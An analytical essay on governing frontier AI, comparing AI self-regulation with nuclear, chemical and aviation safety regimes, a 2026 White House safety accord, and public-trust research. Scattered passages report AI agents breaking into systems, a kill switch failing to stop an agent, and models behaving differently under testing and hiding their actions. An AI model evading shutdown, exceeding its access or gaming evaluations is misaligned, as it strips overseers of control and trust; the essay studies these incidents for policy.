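Commercial pressure does not always have this effect. Around 2000, American utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Previously, regulators had set prices that usually covered a plant's running costs. Critics feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

In a 2014 study, the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors before and after they changed hands with reactors that stayed under the old system. She looked at events such as fires, unplanned shutdowns and serious rule violations, and found that safety had not deteriorated and that some measures had improved. None of the reactors melted down, so she could not directly measure the risk of the worst accidents.

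A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns its owner nothing, so the new owners had a strong financial reason to prevent faults. NRC inspectors also remained on site, and INPO's teams still visited. Hausman's result therefore suggests that commercial companies can run a dangerous technology carefully when a fault costs them money and a regulator can close them down. We can infer little from it about what they would do without the regulator.

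| Case | Who could punish | Who saw the results | Could a member be expelled? | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The trade association, without set penalties | The association; the public saw combined figures | In theory | Pollution 15.9% higher than at similar plants; accidents 69% lower |
| Center for Offshore Safety | The federal regulator, not the centre | Auditors, companies and the regulator; the public sees combined figures | Yes, but it could keep drilling | Members' own incident counts |
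| Stockbrokers | FINRA, then the SEC | The public, through disciplinary records | Yes, and it would lose its business | 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct |
| Boeing's certification unit | The FAA | Boeing, and the FAA in part | The FAA could withdraw the authority | Two crashes, 346 deaths |
| Reactors sold to commercial owners | The NRC; INPO through ratings and insurance | The NRC publishes its findings; INPO's ratings stay private | INPO could suspend a member, putting its insurance at risk | Safety no worse, and better on some measures |

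These cases measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. But where members faced no real penalty, they improved mainly in ways that benefited them. Boeing's case shows that having a penalty in the rules is not enough if the people who could impose it don't know what is happening.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company would monitor what its models can do and whether they break into other systems, and an internal team would check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator would check it from outside, and a committee of independent directors would receive the reports and make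 sure the company fixed any problems.

Nobody can punish a company that fails to do this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that it carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method, so the public could not easily compare companies even if they published their results. The signatories have no procedure for expelling anyone, and a company that left could keep selling its models. They also did not choose an outcome to measure, such as how often a model reached the internet without permission.

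The accord's wording is also loose. A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks wrote in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should". The signatories used those words for the four layers, and used "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and set standards. However, The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a closing line in which the companies say they are "committed to doing this".

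On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

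Responsible Care took seventeen years to require outside certification, so three months is fast. But the auditor could arrive a month before the company has the standards it will be judged by. The directors might then review compliance on the day the standards are due, before anyone has had time to violate them. The first review will therefore probably show whether the company has created the right committees, but reveal little about whether its controls work.

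### A first step or a substitute for law?

Companies can start regulating themselves now, whereas Congress has not passed any of its bills on frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg called the voluntary accord "a start", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), and the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn its steps into law later. If Congress does so, companies will already have auditors and staff who know the work. A public promise also has some legal weight, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead their customers.

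Critics think the accord may make such a law less likely. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the accord let companies "define what counts as safety". Wheeler (2026) makes a similar point about companies setting the scope of their own oversight in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, described the accord as an agreement not to be regulated.

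The chemical industry's history suggests that a voluntary programme can delay regulation but also lead companies to support it later. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Jon Corzine proposed a law requiring chemical plants to assess how terrorists might attack them and to consider safer processes. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously in July 2002. The industry lobbied against it, pointing to a new security code under its voluntary programme, Responsible Care, and the bill never passed. Congress did not give the government power to regulate security at these plants until 2006. During those years, however, the industry's trade association came to support some kind of federal law, partly because its members were paying for security measures while companies outside it were not.

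The government's next steps will probably decide which of these effects is stronger. Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that he was considering mandatory incident reporting. His recommendations are due 120 days after 4 October, which is 1 February 2027, one day after the companies' last deadline. If he recommends law and the president agrees, the companies will have a good reason to make the accord work in the meantime. But Trump has said they should police themselves, and the threat of a law will have little effect if nobody believes it will pass.

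Before the accord existed, AI executives offered to develop common standards with the governments of the G7, a group of rich democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting, provided that government and civil society helped write the standards and somebody could enforce them. This compromise would keep the companies' expertise and add the penalties that early Responsible Care lacked. It seems a better plan than either waiting for a complete law or relying on the accord alone.

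### What to watch for in 2027

Hiring an auditor by the end of December will show very little, because it is cheap and the White House is watching. A better test is whether the auditor can read internal test logs and talk to engineers without a manager present. An auditor who sees only the company's description of its controls would be in much the same position as QinetiQ, which approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports.

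If a company publishes its minimum standards and a summary of an audit that found faults, outsiders can check whether it fixes them. If every company announces a clean result and none releases details, nobody can tell whether the controls are good or the auditor was lenient. If a signatory misses the January deadline, the response of the other five would show whether they are willing to put pressure on one another, as nuclear executives do.

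The best evidence that the accord works would be an auditor's finding that delayed a valuable model when no recent accident had already made delay popular. The signatories' lobbying would also be evidence. A company that keeps its promises at some expense should want what the chemical companies eventually wanted, a law that makes its competitors do the same. If the signatories spend 2027 telling Congress that the accord has made such a law unnecessary, the critics will have been right about the accord's purpose.

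## What makes people trust a hazardous industry?

An auditor's report may satisfy the White House and still leave the public unconvinced. Companies that run dangerous technologies often blame distrust on ignorance and expect people who learn the facts to trust them. The psychologist Paul Slovic thought the cause was that bad news destroys trust faster than good news can build it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that institutions should help people judge whom to trust rather than try to be trusted more.

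### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

The ignorance explanation, which critics call the deficit model, has some appeal because experts often worry less than everyone else. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* cites a 2024 survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. But many of those experts earn their living from AI, so their optimism may not come from knowledge.

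The classic case against the deficit model comes from Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto upland pastures, and the government said there was no risk to health. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there for three weeks. Scientists had studied lowland clay, and expected the hill soil to soon trap the caesium and keep it out of new grass. But the hill soil was acid and peaty, so plants kept absorbing caesium and sheep kept eating it. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, puts the total affected at about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

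Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* draws on long interviews with the farmers, who knew things the scientists needed to know. Officials advised them to keep lambs a little longer on the cleaner valley grass, but there was so little of it that the flocks would have stripped it within days. Researchers testing a mineral that binds caesium fenced sheep into plots on the hillside. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition and spoil the experiment. The researchers ignored them, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

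Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear site on the coast below them. Scientists replied that they could identify the source from the ratio of two kinds of caesium, one of which decays much faster than the other. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl had a ratio of about two to one, and older material from Sellafield about ten to one. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they didn't believe this, many started talking about a reactor fire at the site in 1957 and the secrecy that followed. The interviewers at first thought this didn't answer the question, but later realised that the farmers were judging the new claim by how the authorities had behaved thirty years before. Officials eventually admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

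The farmers were wrong about some things. Some thought that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers had contaminated the hills, and they accused scientists both of hiding the truth and of not knowing it. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* questioned Wynne's interpretation that farmers and scientists were defending their social identities. A simpler interpretation is that the scientists were repeatedly wrong and would not admit it. Wynne (2008) replied that several critics had misunderstood his argument. On either interpretation, better information would have helped, but the scientists themselves lacked much of it.

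Other evidence counts against the deficit model. In Britain's GM Nation debate, most people who studied the subject at length grew more worried. The National Research Council's *Public Engagement on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2015) attributes this to motivated reasoning, in which people give more weight to information that fits what they already believe. It cites a study by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who found that Americans with the most scientific knowledge were the most divided along cultural lines over climate change. Teaching people more science may therefore give both sides better arguments.

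### Why bad news counts for more

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) reports an experiment in which 103 college students read 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant in their community. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, then rated the size of the effect from 1 to 7. One good item was that the plant had reported no safety problems in the past year, and one bad item was that officials had covered up a potential problem. Far more students gave a 7 to the bad items than to the good ones.

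One piece of good news did have a large effect. About 38 per cent of students gave a 7 to the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to close the plant, though this would have been only an average result for a piece of bad news. The finding fits the experience of towns that could refuse a nuclear waste site, since the good news that most impressed the students involved a transfer of power rather than reassurance.

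The students were predicting their reactions to a hypothetical plant, and the good and bad items were not equally informative. Suppose a resident thinks her local plant is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful plant reports no problems in 95 per cent of years, and a careless one in 80 per cent. After one quiet year, she should put the chance that her plant is careful at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54 per cent. Now suppose a cover-up comes to light in 1 per cent of years at careful plants and 20 per cent at careless ones. If she instead learns of a cover-up, the chance falls from 50 per cent to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 5 per cent. It would then take 18 quiet years to return to 50 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that a sensible person could react much as Slovic's students did.

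Prior opinions also matter. Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey of 396 people in Britain about GM food (*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, 2004) again found that bad news affected trust more than good news. But most British people already leaned against GM food, so they might have been giving more weight to news that agreed with them. The results mostly supported this explanation, because people with clear views in either direction interpreted events to fit them. Trust in an industry that starts out popular may therefore be less fragile than Slovic feared.

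### Nuclear power's long recovery

Public support for nuclear power has fallen after accidents. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* puts American support at 69 per cent in 1977 and 46 per cent in 1979, after Three Mile Island. CBS News polls found that 34 per cent approved of building more plants after Chernobyl in 1986, 57 per cent in 2008, and 43 per cent in March 2011, just after the Fukushima accident began.

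The polling firm Gallup asks whether people favour nuclear energy as one way of providing electricity. It found 62 per cent in favour in 2010, 44 per cent in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2025. Gallup linked the low point in 2016 to cheap petrol, and no new accident explains it. Support evidently depends on how much people think they need the energy, as well as how safe they think the plants are.

Support fell suddenly and recovered slowly, which looks like Slovic's asymmetry, but it did recover. These polls also measure support rather than trust, and someone can want more reactors while doubting the companies that run them. American utilities were inspecting one another through INPO throughout the 1980s, yet support was still lower in 1986 than in 1979. Whatever INPO did for safety, most people couldn't see its results, and it could not protect the industry's reputation from a Soviet accident.

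### Well-placed trust

O'Neill gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2002, when British commentators were worrying about a "crisis of trust". She noticed that people who told pollsters they distrusted an institution often went on relying on it. She also thought that increasing trust was a poor aim, since trusting a dishonest institution is a mistake. She wanted people to decide whether to trust an institution based on whether it was trustworthy.

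To judge whether an industry deserves their trust, people need evidence they can use. O'Neill doubted that publishing everything would help, because too many documents can confuse people as much as secrecy does, and officials may write less honestly when they know every word will be public. She preferred information that people could understand and check, and a chance to ask questions. In a later talk, she added that an institution can give others some power over it, as a shop does when it promises to take back unwanted goods.

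This is mainly an argument about what institutions ought to do, but it has an implication researchers could test. If people have a good way to judge companies, trust should rise in the careful ones and fall in the careless ones, though average trust might not change.

### A food regulator that meets in public

After vets first identified mad cow disease (BSE) in November 1986, British ministers insisted for years that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. By Nisbet's count, the disease killed 178 people. A public inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had given too much reassurance because it was so anxious to avoid a panic, but that it had not lied.

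Britain's ministry responsible for food safety also looked after farmers' interests, a conflict like the one that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. In April 2000 the government moved food safety to a new Food Standards Agency. A board rather than a minister runs the agency, and the law lets it publish the advice it gives to ministers. The board debates its policies at meetings that anyone can watch.

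In the agency's Food and You 2 surveys, which began in 2020, roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of respondents who knew something about the agency said they trusted it to do its job. These figures leave out people who had barely heard of it, and there is no equivalent question from the 1980s to compare them with. BSE had also nearly disappeared by 2020, so people might have regained their trust even if the agency's board had met in private.

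The agency faced a harder test with the Cumbrian sheep, because it wanted to remove a safety measure. In the summers of 2010 and 2011, it had flocks in the restricted areas measured when their caesium levels were highest. Its consultants calculated that even people who ate a lot of the lamb would receive no more than 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, about a fifth of the usual limit for the public. The agency published its reasoning and spent 12 weeks asking for evidence that it was wrong. It received 15 replies, most of them supportive, and lifted the controls in June 2012. No consumers complained, which is encouraging, though some may not have known that the controls had been lifted.

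Nisbet, who took part in some of the earlier talks with farmers, says that local officials and independent scientists gradually rebuilt some trust, and that measurements were a key part of their work with farmers. Farmers regained some dignity by helping to monitor their own sheep and discussing the results. They came to respect scientists from a local research institute who spoke plainly and admitted uncertainty. But the institute's good conduct did not repair the reputation of central government, which the farmers still distrusted.

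### Candour or publication?

Watching officials take measurements can weaken trust in the results, so an institution that lets people see its work has to stop claiming more certainty than it has. One farmer told Wynne that 13 or 14 of his sheep had failed a radiation test, and that the official then retested them and got the number down to three. Sheep move while someone holds a counter against them, so the readings vary. The farmer rightly concluded that the official figures were less certain than they sounded.

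INPO keeps its ratings private to encourage candour, so families living near a reactor cannot see or use them. In Live Science, the management researcher Akhil Bhardwaj recommends the nuclear model to AI companies, but says that private regulation without transparency, verification and public authority is little more than "trust-me rhetoric". *Open and transparent research practices and public perceptions*, by Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people rated both universities and companies as more trustworthy when told that the GM crop industry used open research practices. But participants were only told about this openness and did not have to check it, so a company might get the same benefit by claiming openness in a press release.

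A plant that expects its rating to appear in the newspapers has a reason to prepare its staff for the interviews, so the dilemma is real. Institutions can reduce it by separating what people told them from what they found themselves. INPO needs to protect an operator who admits that her colleagues ignore an alarm, but it has less reason to hide that the alarm was faulty and took eight months to repair. The NRC already publishes its own inspection findings, and plants still let inspectors in, though the law requires them to.

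An AI auditor could likewise keep interviews confidential and publish each serious fault once the company had fixed it, or after a fixed delay if it had not. Some staff would still say less, since colleagues might guess who had spoken, but the benefit of publishing the date of each repair would probably outweigh that loss of information.

### What Americans say about AI

Several recent American surveys asked about trust in those who build or regulate AI, or about its pace:

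- **AI companies.** Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center from 17 to 23 February. They asked how much confidence people had "in U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". The answer was "not too much" or "none" for 59 per cent, and "a great deal" or "quite a bit" for 8 per cent.
- **Government.** The same people said how much confidence they had in the government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". Here 67 per cent had little or none, up from 62 per cent in August 2024.
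- **Businesses that use AI.** In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 per cent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30 to 20 per cent.
- **Rules or speed.** In a 2025 Gallup survey, Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, had people choose between keeping safety and data security rules, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules, 9 per cent chose speed and 11 per cent were unsure.
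- **Pace.** Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC poll published on 8 October. AI was developing "too fast" for 64 per cent of adults, at about the right speed for 27 per cent and too slowly for 8 per cent.

Gallup's surveys do not fit the explanation that people distrust AI because they know little about it. The share of Americans who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 70 per cent in 2026, yet the share who think it does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent in the last year. Greater familiarity has not reassured people, though their estimates of their knowledge are unreliable.

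People's prior loyalties seem to affect their trust a good deal. Between August 2024 and February 2026, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. Over that period, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 per cent, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 per cent. Policy also changed, but since both parties saw the same changes, those alone don't easily explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions.

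The polls offer limited evidence of how the summer's accidents affected public opinion. In Pew's February survey, 63 per cent said AI was advancing "too quickly", almost the same share as in an October poll, although the Hugging Face attack and the news of the Medicare breach came in between. But the two polls are hard to compare because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16 per cent chose it. Neither question was about trust, and people who already thought AI was moving too fast had no stronger answer to choose.

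### Using what you don't trust

In Pew's survey, 49 per cent of adults used chatbots, 24 per cent did so every day, and 59 per cent lacked confidence in the companies. Some people were only users or only distrustful, and the overlap could in theory be as small as 8 per cent of adults. It is probably much larger, because young adults are heavy users and are also more negative about AI than older people.

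Using a chatbot requires little trust in its maker. Someone who asks for a recipe can see whether it looks sensible, and can stop using the service at any time. In Pew's survey, 42 per cent of adults used chatbots to search for information, the most common use, and only 4 per cent used them for companionship. People at work may also have little choice about using AI. Someone who stops using it gives up the benefits but remains just as exposed to the dangers that cause the most worry, such as losing a job or people losing control of a powerful model.

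Companies should not treat sales as a sign of consent. A household that buys electricity from a nuclear plant has not agreed to live beside it, and may still object to another being built.

### Rules, but which ones?

The 80 per cent majority for rules does not show agreement on particular rules, because the survey did not cover which ones people wanted. The only drawback it mentioned was slower development, without specifying how much slower or who would lose by it. When Vigers and Lall asked who should write the rules, 54 per cent chose the government and 53 per cent chose companies working together, so some people must have chosen both. There was more agreement about who should do the testing, with 72 per cent choosing independent experts, 48 per cent the government and 37 per cent each company testing its own systems.

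People divide further when they have to pick one regulator. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a poll of 1,001 registered voters, taken from 12 to 15 December 2025, in which 8 in 10 wanted a careful approach. As overseer, 28 per cent preferred the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. The industry's narrow lead seems inconsistent with an August 2023 poll in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, in which 82 per cent of voters did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. But 28 per cent is a minority, and some voters who chose the industry may have distrusted the alternatives even more.

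People may be less willing to support a slowdown when it conflicts with something else they want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September. Very few wanted to stop AI, and more wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A politician could quote this poll to argue for or against a pause. To learn what people would accept, pollsters would need to describe a particular rule, such as a 60-day wait before release, and its likely drawbacks.

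### Telling the explanations apart

In an experiment reported in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) gave people invented news stories about environmental hazards. Readers thought the danger was greater when a story described an evasive agency and an angry public meeting, even though the facts about the hazard were the same. In another of their experiments, about a chemical spill, changing the seriousness of the spill or adding technical detail made very little difference. Readers of a short news story may pay more attention to a quarrel than people who live beside the spill would, but this is still fairly direct evidence that conduct can matter more than information.

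A similar experiment on AI could describe two new companies that nobody has an opinion about, one careful and one careless. Some participants would receive only an accurate account of the risks. If ignorance causes distrust, this group should come to trust both companies more. Others would read about a safety success and a safety failure that independent judges had rated as equally informative. If the failure still had more effect, prior opinion and sensible inference could not fully explain Slovic's asymmetry. A last group would get short audit summaries and a chance to question the auditor. O'Neill's approach would succeed if these people trusted the careful company more and the careless one less.

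Surveys could test part of this outside the laboratory. Pew asks about "U.S. companies" and Gallup about "businesses", so neither can show whether the public distinguishes between developers. Pollsters could ask the same people about each signatory of the White House accord by name, before and after one of them publishes an audit. If one company's bad audit lowers trust in all of them equally, careful companies will gain little from showing the public that they are careful.

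## How far does AI development resemble these industries?

If the public blames every AI developer for one company's failure, AI developers will share an important problem with the nuclear utilities of 1979. But one resemblance proves little, and overall similarity is a poor guide to whether one industry's methods will work in another. Hospitals copied some of the Navy's habits, even though a children's hospital is not much like an aircraft carrier. It is more useful to list the conditions that helped the older industries' methods work and check AI development against each one.

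| Condition | How it helped elsewhere | AI development in late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree what an accident is | Pilots and inspectors knew what to report | Laws mostly define incidents by the harm done, and experts classify the same event differently | Partly |
| Many small failures come before a large one | Airlines could correct a confusing approach before more aircraft crashed | Agents have broken into several systems, with no reported injuries | So far |
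| Companies share a fate | One meltdown brought shutdowns and costs to other companies | One developer's accident can bring rules for all, but rivals may also gain from it | Partly |
| Few operators run similar equipment | Inspectors could compare one control room with dozens of others | A few companies train the largest models, but anyone can run a downloaded one | Only at the frontier |
| The hazard does not respond to testing | A weld that passed inspection was just as strong the next day | A good test result may not predict how a model behaves in use | No |
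| Rules can keep up | A reactor runs for decades with the same basic design | Developers release new models every few months | No |
| A state can enforce the rules | The NRC could close a plant | The EU can order a recall, but American federal law has no equivalent | Partly |

A "no" in one row counts against some proposals for AI much more than others, because the proposals depend on different rows. Confidential reporting depends mainly on the first two. Peer inspection needs companies that have similar equipment and a reason to care about one another's accidents. A regulator needs time and power.

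### Reactors and bombs

Nuclear technology is an especially common comparison for AI. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 papers and reports in English that are mainly about AI risk or governance, engage with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. It leaves out arguments for extending existing treaties to military AI.

Hatz sorted the works into four groups, which cover the early years of atomic research, rivalry between states, international agreements, and safety regulation within a country. Only the last group is mainly about how companies run dangerous plants. She describes it as relatively new and quite optimistic about adapting proven methods. Much of the rest concerns bombs and treaties, so someone who says the nuclear analogy has failed may not object to copying INPO.

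The weaknesses she reports mostly concern international control. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI is advancing faster than nuclear technology did, and private companies lead the work, whereas governments led early nuclear research. Countries also agree less about the danger of AI than they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Some of the scholars she reviewed also warned that because nuclear history happened only once, it is hard to know which policies made the difference.

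Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful because it provides a vocabulary for rivalry between states, makes bold proposals easier to discuss and offers lessons from past mistakes. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. One study she reviewed concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead.

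This defence makes it hard for the analogy to fail, because similarities can serve as models and differences as warnings. Her selection rules also excluded anyone who studied nuclear history and found nothing to recommend. The review is a good guide to how people use the comparison, but it cannot show that a method developed for reactors would work at an AI company.

### Agreeing on what went wrong

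People rarely dispute whether an aircraft has crashed, but it is less clear what counts as "loss of control" over AI. Academics, developers and governments all discuss it, yet *Reframing AI loss of control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) is devoted to the question of what it is.

Experts also disagree about what kind of failure the Hugging Face attack was. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the split in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, the attempt to make models behave as people intend, and expected worse incidents as agents improved. Security specialists mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions.

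The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that legal definitions could also leave similar attacks unreported in Europe unless officials interpret the law with its purpose in mind. It cites two other incidents as examples, the Medicare breach and one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a software repository.

Safety engineers can avoid such disputes. As Kroll and colleagues explain, they first define the losses they want to prevent, then look for hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. People can agree that an agent entered a stranger's computer without permission before they agree on why. INSAG changed its explanation of the Chernobyl accident after six years, but nobody had doubted that the accident happened. Governments could largely meet this condition by listing reportable losses, including some in which nobody is hurt.

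### Running a laboratory like a power station

David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, then resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reported that he wanted frontier developers to resemble nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". He was criticising a system he had helped to build, since he had also led the drafting of OpenAI's written safety policy, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. OpenAI said it kept strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

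Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* notes that Robinson cited a recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Redundancy means having another way to stop it. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail only once in 10,000. Water that leaks through one valve is no better at getting through the next, but an agent that gets past the first safeguard may be able to use what it has learned against the second. If the second then fails half the time, both fail once in 200 attempts.

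Kroll and colleagues criticise organisations that multiply small probabilities and then ignore the risk. Testing AI safeguards in advance gives less assurance than testing valves, because models can behave differently when they detect a test.

Robinson's comparison is most convincing for ordinary human error, which he emphasized. A second engineer can check an agent's network permissions much as a second technician checks a valve. Layers of protection are still worth having against the model itself, but they may not fail independently.

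### When there may be no second chance

Robinson also objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear. He said the company "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He wanted "something much closer to perfection the first time" (Drudge Retort, *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*), because he thought an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single meltdown.

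This is a serious argument against waiting for accidents, but it also counts against the nuclear model. The nuclear industry created INPO and WANO in response to accidents, and could improve because it had survived them. Robinson wrote that AI companies "don't know how" to work with such care, "but other people do". Those people can teach AI companies to plan and check their work, but they learned much of it from failures, so they cannot show anyone how to get a new technology right the first time.

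Nobody knows whether the first large AI accident would be irreversible. The News International reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI safety institute, put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50 per cent. The newspaper adds that nobody can test such predictions.

In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology survey, reported in Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*, 272 experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. A "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or harm to civilisation as a whole. Deepwater Horizon cost BP more than $60 billion, and the oil industry carried on. The survey is therefore weaker evidence than it may look, because it combines damage that a country could repair with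 irreparable damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect warnings before the worst accidents. They point out that the agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. Outsiders also studied the Hugging Face attack quickly. METR published its report about six weeks after the attack, and Platformer says it ran to 91 pages.

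This is good evidence that some early failures are visible, but weaker evidence that later ones will be. More capable agents may hide their actions better, and even the Medicare breach went unnoticed for weeks. A developer that takes irreversible accidents seriously should still study small failures. But it should not treat the fact that failures have been small so far as enough reason to take a further step, particularly one that gives a model abilities that no earlier model had.

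### AI as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the main alternative to nuclear-style control in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They consider AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are. They think it may transform society, but that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that the effects would take decades because many obstacles stand between a new ability and its widespread use.

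*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, favors dealing with AI risk by risk. It argues that governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. It also asks for strong justification for measures that take effect before anyone has shown harm, restrict people not directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking.

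They prefer resilience, which means helping society withstand attacks wherever they come from. Governments could pay specialists to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. Governments could also improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against a biological attack whether or not the attacker had used AI.

By the autumn, after the summer's break-ins, they had revised part of their position. They wanted companies to be liable for what their AI agents do, and thought standards for how developers organise themselves should be a key way to slow frontier AI development. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

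These are significant concessions, because slow adoption gives society time only when the danger comes from adoption. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face without any bank or hospital adopting them. The concessions also bring Narayanan and Kapoor closer to Robinson. A rule about how OpenAI runs its own tests would restrict the company responsible for the harm, so one of their main objections to drastic measures would not apply, though it would still apply to a law that stopped a company from releasing a model because a stranger might misuse it.

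AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it spreads quickly instead, lawmakers who deal with one risk at a time might never catch up.

### A shared fate with China?

Rees called nuclear utilities hostages of one another. In Live Science, Akhil Bhardwaj says the same of AI developers, but he partly means that a reckless company may push its competitors to follow. Companies have a reason to restrain one another if an accident at one would hurt them all, but a race also gives them a reason to copy the least careful. AI developers face both pressures, whereas the utilities of 1979 faced little of the second because most had regional monopolies.

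The second pressure is especially strong between the United States and China. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* says Chinese models have consistently been a few months behind the leading American ones, and that fear of China catching up helps drive American developers. If an accident led Washington to halt American training, Chinese companies could catch up. They might also lose some public trust, but they could reasonably see the accident as good for them overall.

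Nuclear operators in hostile countries can cooperate on safety when an accident at one would harm them all, as they did when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after Chernobyl. But Soviet and American power stations were not competing with each other, and neither government expected to gain a military advantage by running its reactors faster.

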